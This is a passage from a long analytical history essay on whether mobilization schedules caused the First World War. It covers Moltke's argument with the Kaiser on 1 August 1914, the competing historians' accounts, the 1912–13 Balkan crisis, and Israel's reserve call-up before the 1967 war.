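Russia did not comply, and France answered only that it would consult its own interests. The remaining steps took four days.

| Date | Steps toward war |
|---|---|
| 1 August | France and then Germany order general mobilization; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg; Germany gives Belgium twelve hours to let its army through |
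| 3 August | Belgium refuses; Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

The mobilization schedule even included a deadline for Belgium, requiring an answer by six in the evening on the second day. The Germans ultimately demanded one by the morning of that day.

### The evening of 1 August

Wilhelm ordered mobilization at five in the afternoon. Moltke was on his way back from the palace when he received a message to return at once. He described what happened next in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* ("Reflections and Memories"), written in November 1914, after he had lost his command. He was ill, had no notes and warned that his dates might be wrong, as some of them are. He also had a reputation to defend, but he meant the account only for his wife, and it does not make him look strong.

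At the palace he found the Kaiser and Bethmann overjoyed by a telegram from Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London. Lichnowsky understood the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, to be offering a guarantee that France would stay out of the war if Germany took no hostile action against it. "So we simply deploy the whole army in the east!" Wilhelm said.

Moltke replied that this was impossible because no one could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. Planning it took a full year of hard work, he said, and the plan could not be changed once it was settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food instead of an army fit to fight. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," said Wilhelm. The remark hurt Moltke, whose uncle, the elder Moltke, had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria and France.

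Wilhelm had known for years that Germany planned to attack France before Russia. During the Balkan crisis of 1908–09, he remarked that Germany must take Paris before it could march against Moscow. He seems to have thought he could still change this order, while Moltke considered it settled.

Moltke eventually persuaded the Kaiser to let the deployment run as planned, saying that once it was complete, they could move as much of the army east as they liked. They drafted a reply to London in which Germany would gladly accept the offer and leave France alone if France stayed quiet, but for technical reasons its armies first had to assemble on the French border. Moltke also wanted Verdun and Toul as security, but the others refused because the demand would show distrust of Britain.

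Bethmann then raised the issue of Luxembourg. Under the mobilization plan, the 16th Division was to occupy the country on the first day to secure railways needed for the western deployment. According to Weapons and Warfare, the planners treated Luxembourg differently from other neighbors because it belonged to a customs union with Germany. Bethmann said the troops must not enter under any circumstances, because this would directly threaten France and make the British guarantee worthless. Wilhelm told an aide to stop the division without consulting Moltke. When Moltke protested that he needed the railways, he was told to use others.

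Moltke went home and wept. When Lieutenant Colonel Gerhard Tappen brought him the written order confirming the halt, Moltke threw down his pen and refused to sign. A small advance party had already crossed into Luxembourg that evening, and the army had to call it back.

At eleven the Kaiser summoned Moltke again and handed him a telegram from King George V, who knew nothing of any guarantee and thought that Lichnowsky must have misunderstood. "Now you can do what you like," Wilhelm said. Moltke telegraphed the 16th Division to go ahead. To justify the new order, he added that France had just mobilized, although by his own account he had known this for hours.

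### Could the trains have gone east?

Van Evera notes that many later writers have thought the German officers exaggerated the difficulty of turning east. One of those he cites, Barbara Tuchman, describes General Hermann von Staabs, a railway specialist on the general staff who took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. After the war, Staabs published a book of charts to show that, given notice on 1 August, the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east by 15 August.

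The timetable partly supports him. The first day of mobilization was 2 August, so the main wave of war transports would not begin until the evening of the 6th. Until then most reservists were only traveling to their own units, as they had to do whichever enemy they would fight. On the evening of 1 August the staff therefore had five days before most of the army had to set off for any front.

But five days was little time to reschedule more than 4,000 trains while the railways were busy with mobilization. The last full eastern schedule was sixteen months out of date. The papers for 1913–14 still include a second eastern deployment, but only as a study. The eastern railways were also a known weakness, since Stevenson mentions new trunk lines among the German plans of 1914. Staabs had years to draw up his charts, without the pressure of a mobilization. His case shows that the lines might have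 carried the men, but not that the staff could have organized the move in a week.

Moltke's own compromise suggests that sending the army east was not "impossible." If it could go east after deploying in the west, the choice was between an immediate, risky change and a slower one later. His better argument was about France. He thought it absurd to march into Russia with a mobilized French army behind him and only a British promise to hold it back. Like Dobrorolsky's objection to partial mobilization in Russia, this was a judgment about what an enemy would do, but Moltke presented it as a technical limit of the railways.

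### The French ten-kilometer order

France tried to prepare for war without appearing to begin one. On 30 July its government ordered that no one, not even a patrol, cross a line running from the Luxembourg border to the Swiss border, on average ten kilometers inside France. According to *Military Operations*, the British official history, the aim was to avoid a frontier incident.

Despite the order, France continued the preliminary measures it had begun on 25 July, and on 1 August it called up its whole army. The government had separated how ready its troops were from where they stood, two things that the German plan joined together.

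France gave up little by keeping its troops ten kilometers from the border. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned the cabinet that for each day France delayed calling up reservists after the Germans had started, it would lose ten to twelve miles (about 16 to 19 kilometers) of territory. By his estimate, a ten-kilometer strip was equivalent to a little more than half a day's delay. He was in any case holding back his main forces until he knew what the Germans would do.

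The order achieved little in Berlin. The German staff's border papers for 1913–14 mention unconfirmed intelligence that the French might attack by surprise from their peacetime garrisons before declaring war, and the order should have eased that fear. But Germany's plan required an attack on France wherever the French troops stood. When Germany declared war on 3 August, it falsely accused French airmen of bombing German railways.

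The order was more useful with other audiences. Mombauer points out that French military leaders did not want their allies or their own people to see France as the aggressor. The French government told London about the order on the day it was issued. It is hard to say how much this swayed the British, because the German march into Belgium soon united their divided cabinet anyway.

Germany could not have copied the idea. Troops ten kilometers behind the border could not have seized Luxembourg's railways on the first day.

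### The five questions for Germany

1. Did moving first pay? At Liège, its planners were sure that it did. The raid only half succeeded. The Germans took the city on 7 August, but the last forts held out until the 16th, about a day after the main deployment was due to finish. The army therefore lost little by the delay, and it did get the railway. A later attack might have found a stronger garrison and wrecked tunnels. Mobilizing ahead of Russia mattered less, if Falkenhayn was right about the two or three days.

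2. Could a rival tell preparation from attack? There was nothing to tell apart, because the attack was part of the mobilization. But Germany's rivals could not see this from outside, since the planners had hidden the raid even from their own chancellor. A Russian who judged Germany by his own army would have expected time for talks after both sides had mobilized.

3. Could Germany pause or reverse? It could stop one division with a telephone call, and it did. The political cost of stopping was probably higher for Germany than for Russia, because each day of delay gave the Belgians time to prepare. Turning the whole army east was a much larger matter, and Moltke would consider it only after the western deployment was complete.

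4. Could it sustain its readiness? The men could have stayed in the field, but their advantage would not have lasted. Germany's western deployment would be complete around 15 August, while Russian reinforcements would keep arriving for weeks after that. In this respect Germany resembled Schelling's fueled missile.

5. How long did its leaders have? They took about an hour and a quarter on 31 July to answer the confirmed news from Russia, and they had six hours the next evening to consider a different war. Moltke was convinced that Wilhelm would never have signed the mobilization order if Lichnowsky's telegram had arrived half an hour earlier.

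## Whether the mobilization schedules caused the war

As the crisis of 1914 turned into war, generals in St. Petersburg and Berlin insisted that nobody could safely change a mobilization plan at short notice. Historians have argued ever since about whether this rigidity caused the war. If it did, 1914 is mainly a lesson about badly designed plans, but if governments knowingly chose war, better plans might have changed little except when it began.

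### War by timetable

The first view takes its name from *War by Timetable*, a short book that the British historian A. J. P. Taylor published in 1969. Taylor thought no government had set out to start a general war. In his account, each mobilized to deter the others, and when deterrence failed, the railway plans gave none of them a way to stop. Barbara Tuchman, whom Trachtenberg quotes, had written in 1962 that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." Schelling applied the same idea to nuclear bombers and missiles.

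The idea of an accidental war in 1914 was useful to Cold War strategists because they feared an accidental nuclear war, as the historian Stephen Schuker points out in Jervis and colleagues. The American government subsidized a simulation in which participants played the leaders of 1914, and its organizers concluded that, on a rational basis, the war should not have broken out. The "hotline" that linked Moscow and Washington from 1963 also came partly from Schelling's worry about repeating the miscalculations of 1914. None of this makes Taylor or Schelling wrong, but it helps explain why the idea became more widely accepted than the archival evidence justified.

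The best evidence that the schedules caused the war is what the generals said at the time. Moltke told the Kaiser that he could not turn the army east, and Dobrorolsky warned that a partial mobilization would wreck a general one. But both rulers overrode their generals, the tsar for most of a day and the Kaiser for an evening. Stopping was therefore possible, but the schedules made it disruptive, and increasingly so as more men and trains began to move. A defender of Taylor can still argue that frightened governments were never going to accept that disruption.

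### Leaders who knew the risk

Marc Trachtenberg disputed this school's view in an essay of 1990–91, arguing that civilians everywhere had kept control of the decision. Schuker gives examples from several capitals. In London the cabinet decided, and the army had no political role. In Paris, early in 1912, General Joffre wanted to advance to Namur to meet the expected German march through Belgium, but the premier, Raymond Poincaré, refused because it would alienate Britain. When the Russian chief of staff told Nicholas that nobody could stop the mobilization, Nicholas told him to "stop it all the same."

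A government can control its army and still misjudge the consequences of its orders, and Trachtenberg's case is weaker on this point. He argues that the Russians knew Germany had to beat France before Russia was ready, and therefore knew that Germany could not wait while they mobilized. They did know that Germany would be in a hurry, but not about the four-day deadline at Liège, which even the German chancellor had probably not heard of. Most likely, they knowingly took a risk of war but underestimated it.

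In 2017 Trachtenberg returned to the subject and gave the military measures a larger role in his explanation. He noted that serious diplomacy began only after these measures had begun. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July, pressing Vienna to negotiate, followed the news of Russia's partial mobilization. On the 29th Edward Grey had warned Berlin that Britain would probably join a continental war, but had added that mediation could win Austria "every possible satisfaction." By the 31st Grey was ready to go further and say that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. By then Russia's general mobilization was under way and Berlin knew of it.

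Trachtenberg largely agrees that the mobilization cut off a settlement, but he points out that the governments were talking only because military preparations had frightened them. A mobilization can convince a rival that you are not bluffing, so that he offers terms, or that you are so hostile that he had better fight you while he still can. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be stronger, and Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both on the same night.

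Schuker objects that this brings back the railway timetable explanation, which the earlier essay had disposed of. That is partly fair. If mobilization ended talks that would normally have succeeded, as Trachtenberg says, then the schedules helped cause the war. But Trachtenberg's own evidence gives reason to doubt that the talks would have succeeded. He finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement, especially to how Austria could get satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereign rights. A few more days would have given the diplomats time to look for an answer, but there may not have been one.

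### The cult of the offensive

Other scholars blame what soldiers and politicians believed about war. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that Europeans thought attackers had the advantage just as rifles, machine guns and barbed wire were giving it to defenders. Joffre said that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive." Some Belgian officers also wanted their small neutral country to attack, to ensure against its "being ignored."

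The future Marshal Foch even offered a proof that better guns favored the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000, and Foch concluded that the attackers' advantage grows with it.

He had left out that the attackers walk across a field while the defenders lie in a trench. Suppose a bullet has a 2 percent chance of hitting a man in the open and a 0.2 percent chance of hitting one under cover, and the field takes ten minutes to cross. With the slow guns, about 1,800 attackers arrive to face about 960 defenders. With the fast guns, fewer than 300 arrive to face more than 750, so the attackers lose even though their surplus of bullets is ten times as large.

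Jack Snyder, whose work Van Evera cites, traced such errors to the armies themselves. He argued that professional soldiers like to attack because an attacker can follow his own plan instead of waiting for the enemy's. He also argued that attacking gives an army a more important job and a better claim to run its own affairs.

The belief that attack is strong matters for mobilization because it determines how much a state expects to gain by being ready first. If attack is strong, or people think it is, a two-day lead might win a province or a war, whereas against a strong defense it would win only a few villages. Van Evera argues that the belief gives states more reason to mobilize or strike first, and more reason to fight a preventive war, since even a small future shift in the military balance looks fatal. On this view, the railways were dangerous only because generals overestimated what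 an attack could achieve once the troops arrived.

The main objection is that Moltke, the most important general, may not have believed in the offensive he would have to conduct. Drawing on the German historian Stig Förster, Trachtenberg reports that Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Some staff studies concluded that surrounding and destroying the French army, the aim of Schlieffen's plan, was "absolutely unachievable." According to Van Evera, Chancellor Bethmann expected a "brief storm." If both reports are right, Bethmann had more faith in the offensive than Moltke did.

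The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from one if the chance came. The letter, which Schuker discusses, shows how a government could doubt that it would win quickly and still prefer to fight. Jagow expected Russia to be much stronger in a few years, and Moltke likewise thought that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but soon would not be. The cult of the offensive therefore explains fairly well why a few days at Liège seemed so valuable, but less well why Germany accepted the war at all. Schuker adds that in France and Britain, belief in the offensive shaped strategy but never policy.

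### Did Germany choose the war?

The historian Fritz Fischer argued in two books, published in 1961 and 1969, that Germany's leaders had wanted a war before Russia grew too strong, had in effect decided on one at a "war council" on 8 December 1912, and had used the Sarajevo murders to start it. In his view, Russia's mobilization only gave them a pretext. For decades many historians accepted at least his general verdict.

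Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found errors in how he used his sources. Fischer cited a memorandum of 14 December to show that Bethmann wanted to prepare the public for war after the war council, but in it the chancellor calls the army's and navy's new proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbids press agitation in their favor. Fischer also quoted Bethmann telling Prussian ministers on 30 July 1914 that Austria had forced Russia to mobilize, as evidence that Berlin did not think Russia's general mobilization decisive. But Berlin had no reliable confirmation of that mobilization until the next day, so Bethmann must have meant the partial one. In 1988 Fischer denied ever having said that Germany planned the war long in advance. Schuker considers these errors minor given how many newly opened files Fischer was working through, and he still accepts Fischer's main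 verdict, but he agrees that the war council produced almost nothing.

The political scientist Dale Copeland bases his version of the case on what each government preferred. He also cites the Berlin deliberations of December 1912, which he says made clear that Germany needed more time to build up its army and finish the Kiel Canal. He argues that knowing what a government chose requires knowing how it ranked all the outcomes open to it, and he compares his ranking for Germany with the one he thinks Trachtenberg's argument implies.

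| Germany's preference | According to Copeland | As Copeland reads Trachtenberg |
|---|---|---|
| First | Continental war with allies | Local war in the Balkans |
| Second | Local war in the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| Third | Negotiated peace | Status quo |
| Fourth | Status quo | Continental war with allies |
| Last | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

A government with the right-hand ranking gambles on a local success and may end up in a war it did not want, while one with the left-hand ranking wants the war, provided that Austria joins. In the earlier calculation, a state waits as long as P × L < F, and F, what it loses by moving first, was positive. For Copeland's Germany, war with Austria's help was better than peace, so F is negative. Waiting is then never worthwhile, however unlikely an attack is, and reassurance about Russian intentions would have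 been useless. Without Austria's help, F is positive again. This gave Germany a reason to let Russia mobilize first, so that Austria and German workers would think they were defending themselves.

Copeland has four main pieces of evidence from July and August 1914, of uneven quality.

On 8 July Chancellor Bethmann told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its enemies. Copeland takes this to mean that Bethmann saw peace as second best. One adverb is weak evidence for that, but the remark does show that he was content with either result.

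On 31 July a German official reportedly admitted that Berlin's only fear was that Russia would back down. The account comes from the memoirs of the British ambassador in St. Petersburg, who heard it from a neutral diplomat.

On 1 August, when the Kaiser thought France might stay neutral, Moltke burst out that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. An admiral recorded the remark in his diary, which makes it better evidence. But it is evidence about Moltke, who had wanted war for years, and only indirectly about the chancellor.

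The strongest evidence is Germany's declaration of war on Russia that evening. Germany would not be ready to attack Russia for weeks and had no military need to declare war yet. Copeland concludes that Bethmann wanted to stop Austria and Russia from reaching a settlement. A less sinister possibility is that Germany needed to be at war with Russia to justify attacking France at once.

Bethmann's telegram of 30 July counts against all this. A chancellor who wanted a continental war above everything had no obvious reason to demand that Vienna negotiate. Copeland would presumably call the telegram part of the effort to shift the blame to Russia, which is possible. But it fits more easily with Trachtenberg's milder view (1990–91) that Berlin took a hard line knowing that this would probably lead to war, and thinking that war now would not be so bad. The difference between the two views matters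 for the study of mobilization, though Schuker finds it hair-splitting. If Trachtenberg is right, a slower schedule would have given Bethmann's second thoughts time to take effect, but on Copeland's view he had none.

Keir Lieber, another political scientist, agrees with Copeland that German leaders chose war deliberately. In a 2007 article, he argued that they expected a long and bloody war and started it to dominate the continent. Copeland thinks they acted from fear of decline instead, but in both accounts they were in control of their decisions and understood how the machine gun had changed warfare.

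### Was everyone thinking this way?

Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking shaped German policy but denies that this set Germany apart. General Edouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that strategically France "would never find a better occasion." On 6 August President Poincaré wrote in his diary that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation, since peace would leave Germany as powerful as ever.

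Copeland replies that these men thought war was coming whatever they did, and were choosing only between fighting it alongside Russia and fighting it alone. A state starts a truly preventive war when it could have peace but peace is making it weaker. Peace was making France and Russia stronger, at least until 1917, so before the crisis they had good reason to prefer it. Schuker adds that Castelnau had no influence on policy and that a mainly agricultural country of 41 million would hardly have chosen to attack an industrial one of 68 million.

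The critics have the stronger case on this point, though not for every reason they give. Copeland says that the French evidence comes mostly from late July 1914, but much of it is older. In October 1912 Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that he was "not afraid" of having to start a war under certain circumstances, and later that year Castelnau told the Russian military attaché that he would like a war. But there is no sign that the French government meant to act on such talk. Much of this evidence comes from the historian Stefan Schmidt, and according to Schuker even Schmidt found no responsible official who proposed using the Balkan troubles as an excuse for preventive war. A letter that Trachtenberg himself cites in a footnote also shows that Castelnau privately thought the army would be in better technical shape if the war came a year later. Poincaré's diary entry is harder to dismiss,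 but he wrote it after Germany had declared war on France.

The critics disagree about whether Germany's fear of Russia made sense. Copeland thinks it did, since Russia had three times Germany's population and was industrializing fast with French money. Schuker calls it a paranoid fantasy. He sides with Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who replied to Jagow that the general staff had been predicting a Russian attack since Bismarck's day and none had come. Robert Jervis, introducing the exchange, finds the fear reasonable enough, whatever one thinks of Germany's response.

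Historians have meanwhile moved toward spreading the responsibility. In *July 1914 revisited and revised*, Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) describe research in which Serbia appears more culpable, Russia more assertive and Britain less effective than in older books, although they keep Germany central to any explanation. Spreading the blame more widely does not revive the timetable theory, because several governments can each take a deliberate risk.

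### The winter crisis of 1912–13

A similar crisis eighteen months earlier ended in peace, so these accounts can be tested against it. In October 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies attacked the Ottoman Empire and won quickly. Serbian troops pushed toward the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary was determined to deny Serbia a port there, and Russia backed Serbia.

Russia held a trial mobilization in the autumn of 1912, then kept its oldest class of conscripts in uniform past the end of their term. According to Stevenson, this enlarged the standing army by 350,000 men. That was nearly half of the three quarters of a million extra soldiers under arms across Europe by early 1913. Austria-Hungary strengthened its forces in Galicia, facing Russia, and in Bosnia, facing Serbia.

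An army is normally weak in the autumn, when it discharges its best-trained conscripts and takes in recruits who cannot yet shoot. By delaying the discharge, Russia kept several hundred thousand trained soldiers without calling up reservists or clearing railway lines. It could keep them for months, though this took some money and caused some discontent, and it could reverse the measure by sending them home.

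In November 1912 Russia came close to a much more dangerous step, when the war minister, Sukhomlinov, wanted to mobilize the Kiev military district and part of the Warsaw district against Austria. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that this could well start a war for which Russia was unprepared. Sukhomlinov answered that war was unavoidable and that "it would be profitable for us to begin it as soon as possible." Most ministers seemed to side with Sukhomlinov, but the tsar dropped the plan. Kokovtsov says he had persuaded the tsar to keep the old conscripts for up to six more months instead. The story comes from Kokovtsov's own memoirs, which show him acting sensibly, and Trachtenberg notes that a leading historian of Russia advises some caution about it. Sukhomlinov may also have been posturing, as he did again in 1914.

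The two armies faced each other through the winter. Early in February 1913 the Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, sent Prince Gottfried zu Hohenlohe to St. Petersburg with a personal letter for Tsar Nicholas II. Hohenlohe had served there as military attaché, and Nicholas liked him. In March, after about five weeks of negotiations, the two governments announced that Austria-Hungary would reduce its forces in Galicia and Russia would discharge the conscripts it had held back. Austria-Hungary kept its reinforcements facing Serbia in place.

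Germany meanwhile held Austria back. On 10 February, in a letter Copeland quotes, Bethmann told Berchtold that Russia could hardly stand by while Austria attacked Serbia, and that forcing a solution now would be "an error of incalculable magnitude." His reason was that the conflict might later be settled in conditions "essentially more favorable to us." Moltke wrote to his Austrian counterpart the same day that a European war must come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs."

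Copeland considers the winter crisis of 1912–13 decisive. He says Germany saw Russia mobilize then and did nothing because its own preparations were incomplete, whereas by July 1914 they were complete. But Russia did not mobilize in 1912–13 in the sense that mattered to the German staff. It did not call up reservists en masse or start moving an army to the frontier by train, and the one proposal to begin doing so failed. The crisis therefore does not show that Germany could have tolerated a Russian general mobilization, and Taylor could fairly say that his mechanism had never been triggered.

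The other half of Copeland's comparison is sounder. Germany restrained Austria in February 1913, warned it again that summer, and urged it on in July 1914. Mobilization schedules cannot explain that change, since nobody was mobilizing on 5 July. Something had changed what German leaders wanted or were willing to risk. The archduke's murder and Austria's growing weakness were part of the reason, but the military balance had also shifted. France and Russia had agreed on their new railways, and on 7 July 1914 the Russian legislature gave final approval to a four-year program to enlarge the army.

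### What had changed by 1914

Russia's attitude had hardened after it gave way to Austria over Bosnia in 1909 and again over the borders of Albania at the end of 1912. Echevarria (2015), in *Strategy and Arms Races*, describes how the powers of the period used mobilizations and arms programs to intimidate one another, and how the losers resolved to be stronger next time. Sazonov reasoned in July 1914 that a third retreat in five years would end Russia's standing in the Balkans. The tsar had dismissed Kokovtsov early that year, so he was no longer there to argue with Sazonov.

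French encouragement is a less convincing explanation, although Trachtenberg emphasizes it. France was also pushing Russia in late 1912, when the French war minister was annoyed that Russia was not being tougher over Serbia, and no war followed.

The 1914 dispute was also harder to contain. In 1912 the question was where Serbia's border should run, and the great powers could settle that by negotiating in London. In 1914 Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum and then declared war on it. Hohenlohe's negotiations took five weeks, almost three times as long as the whole 1914 crisis, from the ultimatum to the fighting in Belgium.

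The plans had become tighter, partly because each government concluded from the winter crisis of 1912–13 that it should be ready sooner next time. Russia's rules for secret early preparations and Moltke's decision to keep only the western deployment plan both dated from the spring of 1913. Germany enlarged its army that summer, and France responded by extending conscript service from two years to three.

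### What each account makes of the precedent

If Taylor and Schelling are right, the remedy is mostly technical, and Russia's planned reform of its mobilization districts might have preserved the peace if the crisis had come a few months later. Van Evera and Snyder would add that the same railways could have been quite safe under generals who understood how much trenches favored the defender.

Copeland and Lieber argue that Germany wanted war, so redesigning the schedules would have done little to prevent it. Germany would have found another occasion, or another pretext in the same crisis. Its rivals could have stopped it only by changing what it expected to gain, for example if Britain had made its intentions clear early in July. On this view, the schedules determined when the war began and, at the end, removed the last few chances to stop it.

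Trachtenberg's later position implies that slower mobilizations would have given Grey and Bethmann more time but would also have reduced the fear that had pushed the diplomats to act. If a government makes its preparations completely safe, its rival may ignore them.

Some claims hold whichever of these accounts is right. Large forces can stand ready for months without a war if nobody has to attack to keep an advantage, as Russian and Austro-Hungarian forces did in the winter of 1912–13. The German plan was dangerous in a way the Russian plan was not, because under it an order to mobilize was also an order to invade. Schuker, who blames Germany for the war, and Trachtenberg, who spreads the blame, both accept this about the German plan.

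Trachtenberg and Copeland can also agree that Russia's general mobilization set the timing of Germany's, but they disagree about why. Trachtenberg thinks German generals were reacting to a real loss of time, while Copeland thinks the chancellor had been waiting for Russia to mobilize first. Either way, Berlin sent its ultimatums within hours of the news, and Russia's mobilization would have served a government looking for an excuse as well as one with an honest reason to hurry.

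Finally, the belief that war was inevitable made delay look worthless to the people who held it. Sukhomlinov used it to argue for mobilizing in 1912, Sazonov used it with the tsar on 30 July 1914, and Moltke had been using it for years. Scholars still disagree about where the belief came from. Copeland says Germany created it by wanting war, while Trachtenberg says the powers learned it from one another in the Balkans.

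## Later mobilizations: Israel in 1967 and India in 2001–02

So many pressures acted at once in 1914 that historians still argue about which of them mattered. Two later crises help separate them. In May 1967 Israel called up an army that it could not keep mobilized for long, and it attacked after three weeks. In December 2001 India mobilized an army that took about three weeks to reach the Pakistani border, stayed there until October 2002, and withdrew without a war.

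### Egypt enters Sinai

The 1967 crisis began in the second week of May, when Soviet officials wrongly told Syria, and apparently Egypt, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, later said that Israel had two companies facing three Syrian regiments. Egypt had a defense pact with Syria, and its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into Sinai, the desert peninsula between Egypt and Israel. United Nations troops had separated the two countries there since the war of 1956.

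Egypt marched its columns openly through Cairo, whereas Russia had tried to hide its early preparations in 1914. Aharon Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought Egypt publicized the move to win prestige and deter Israel from attacking Syria. Israel was planning no such attack, which is partly why the move surprised it. Yariv's officers had heard the Syrian reports but dismissed them, knowing the reports were untrue. Siman-Tov and Even (2018), in *The Six Day War*, consider this a mistake, because the Egyptians did not know that.

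| Date in 1967 | Egypt and its allies | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 May | Egypt moves troops into Sinai and asks the UN force to withdraw | Quietly calls up about 16,000 reservists |
| 19 May | The UN force leaves its posts | Orders a much larger call-up |
| 22–23 May | Egypt closes the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat | Calls up most of its remaining field units and agrees to wait 48 hours |
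| 30 May | Jordan signs a defense pact with Egypt | |
| 4–5 June | | The cabinet votes for war, and the air force attacks the next morning |

Rabin told members of parliament on 26 May that he had deliberately kept the first stage of the call-up small to avoid making things worse (Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, 1967). Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, dates an order for total mobilization to 19 May, but a week later Rabin said that tens of thousands of men were still at home. The order probably allowed the army to call them up in stages.

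### An army that could not stay mobilized

Schelling described Israel's problem a year before it arose, in a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints. He pointed out that Israel's reserve was too large to keep mobilized indefinitely. Once Israel called up its reservists, it would have to choose between striking before the enemy had assembled and waiting to see whether both sides could send their men home.

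Including reserves, Israel's army had 264,000 soldiers in a country of fewer than three million people. The Israeli writer Uri Avnery recalled men disappearing from the streets, offices and factories, while Nasser could move his regular divisions without disturbing life in Egypt. According to JTA's *Israel Cabinet Approves Measures Taken After Withdrawal of U.N. Troops*, ministers were offered a decree for drafting civilians into essential jobs if the call-up grew. The historian Yaacov Lozowick writes in Tablet's *Secret Transcripts Six Day War* that by 26 May ministers knew the economy could not bear full mobilization for long.

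For an army like this, the earlier condition for waiting, P × L < F, needs another term. Let c be the cost of each further day of mobilization, and t the number of days the state expects to wait. It will then wait only if

P × L + c × t < F.

With the earlier figures of F = 40, L = 100 and a 30 percent chance of attack, and with each day costing 1, t must be less than ten. Such a state can give a mediator two days but not two weeks. (The days already paid for don't count, because no decision can recover them.)

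On 23 May, Israel's ministers readily agreed to President Lyndon Johnson's request to wait 48 hours. Some American officials later believed that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol had promised them two weeks, but a note in the U.S. State Department's *Prewar Crisis, May 15–June 4, 1967* records that one of them, Harold Saunders, feared they were reading too much into the conversation. On 4 June, Foreign Minister Abba Eban told the cabinet that the American plan to break the blockade with an international convoy needed another week or more, and the cabinet voted for war that day.

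But Israel could also reduce c, and in the last week of May it did so by releasing about 30,000 reservists. Israel's Ministry of Defense, in *The "Waiting Period"*, attributes the release to the burden on the economy. Kurtulus thinks it may have been a trick to make the Arab governments relax, and it could easily have been both. Sending men home also raises L, because a surprise attack would then meet fewer defenders.

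Mobilizing also helped Israel diplomatically. In *Prime Minister Levi Eshkol's Radio Address to the Nation*, Eshkol called the army's readiness "a crucial factor in motivating world diplomatic activity." But mobilizing also makes it harder to back down. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) models this effect. To illustrate with a simple example, suppose a disputed territory is worth 100, fighting costs 40, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of the forces both sides have mobilized. With half its rival's forces, the state wins one time in three, so fighting is worth 33 − 40 = −7 and it does better to give way. If it mobilizes until the forces are equal, fighting is worth 50 − 40 = 10. The state has already paid for the extra troops whether or not it fights, so that expense no longer deters it from fighting. A government that mobilized in order to bargain may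 now prefer war to giving way.

### The other reasons for striking

The drain on the economy was probably not the strongest pressure on Israel. Egypt's aircraft stood unprotected on their airfields, vulnerable to a surprise attack. On 21 May the cabinet minister Yisrael Galili was already asking how the air force could destroy them before Egypt struck. When Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June, Egypt lost 304 of its 419 warplanes on the ground. Israel would have gained from such a strike even if its soldiers had all been regulars and its economy had not suffered.

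That gain seemed to be shrinking. On 31 May Yariv's research department predicted that if Israel waited another two or three weeks, Egypt would bring troops home from its war in Yemen, Soviet equipment would arrive, and each day would reduce Israel's chance of controlling the air. On 2 June the generals made the same case to the full cabinet. Mordechai Hod, who commanded the air force, said that every 24 hours of delay could increase Israel's losses. The southern commander showed three maps of the Egyptian forces, each showing a larger force than the last. In Lozowick's summary of the meeting, none of the generals mentions the economy.

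Fear of being hit first also mattered, though how much is harder to judge. The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), written two days before the war, describes the Israelis as confident of victory but nervous about an Egyptian air strike on their cities or airfields. Kurtulus argues that Egypt could not have done to Israel what Israel did to Egypt, because Israel had been building concrete shelters for its fighters since 1956. This is a reasonable point about the aircraft, although Kurtulus infers that the shelters were finished without showing that they were. The ministers still had to decide based on what they believed, and they expected many thousands of deaths if Egypt struck first.

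Yariv told the parliamentary committee on 26 May that Egypt had planned to enter Sinai and had improvised the rest. Nasser had wanted the UN troops only to move back from the border. But the UN secretary-general, U Thant, said publicly that Egypt was entitled to have them leave altogether, and after that Nasser could hardly ask for less. Once his own soldiers held the shore of the straits, he had to decide whether to let Israeli ships pass. Yariv thought Nasser was ready to accept a war, and perhaps to provoke one, but called an outright Egyptian attack "the most unlikely scenario."

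That same day, Israel was telling Washington that an Egyptian and Syrian attack was imminent. Dean Rusk (1967), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, told the president that American intelligence did not confirm this. Yaakov Herzog of the Israeli foreign ministry told the committee that one reason for the warning was that, if Israel had to act alone, the Americans could not complain afterwards that it had "Pearl Harbored" them. The alarm was not simply invented, since Rabin told ministers on the 26th that he had evidence that Egypt intended to attack, and two days later Yariv had come to think that Nasser was willing to do it.

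Nasser gained from the crisis even without a war, because his standing in the Arab world rose with every day that the blockade lasted. If Israel sent its reservists home, it would leave the straits closed and an Egyptian army estimated at 50,000 to 80,000 men on its border. Israel had also voted on 22 May to treat a closure as a cause for war. In early 1913 Russia and Austria-Hungary could stand down together because each gave something up, but nobody had arranged such a bargain in 1967.

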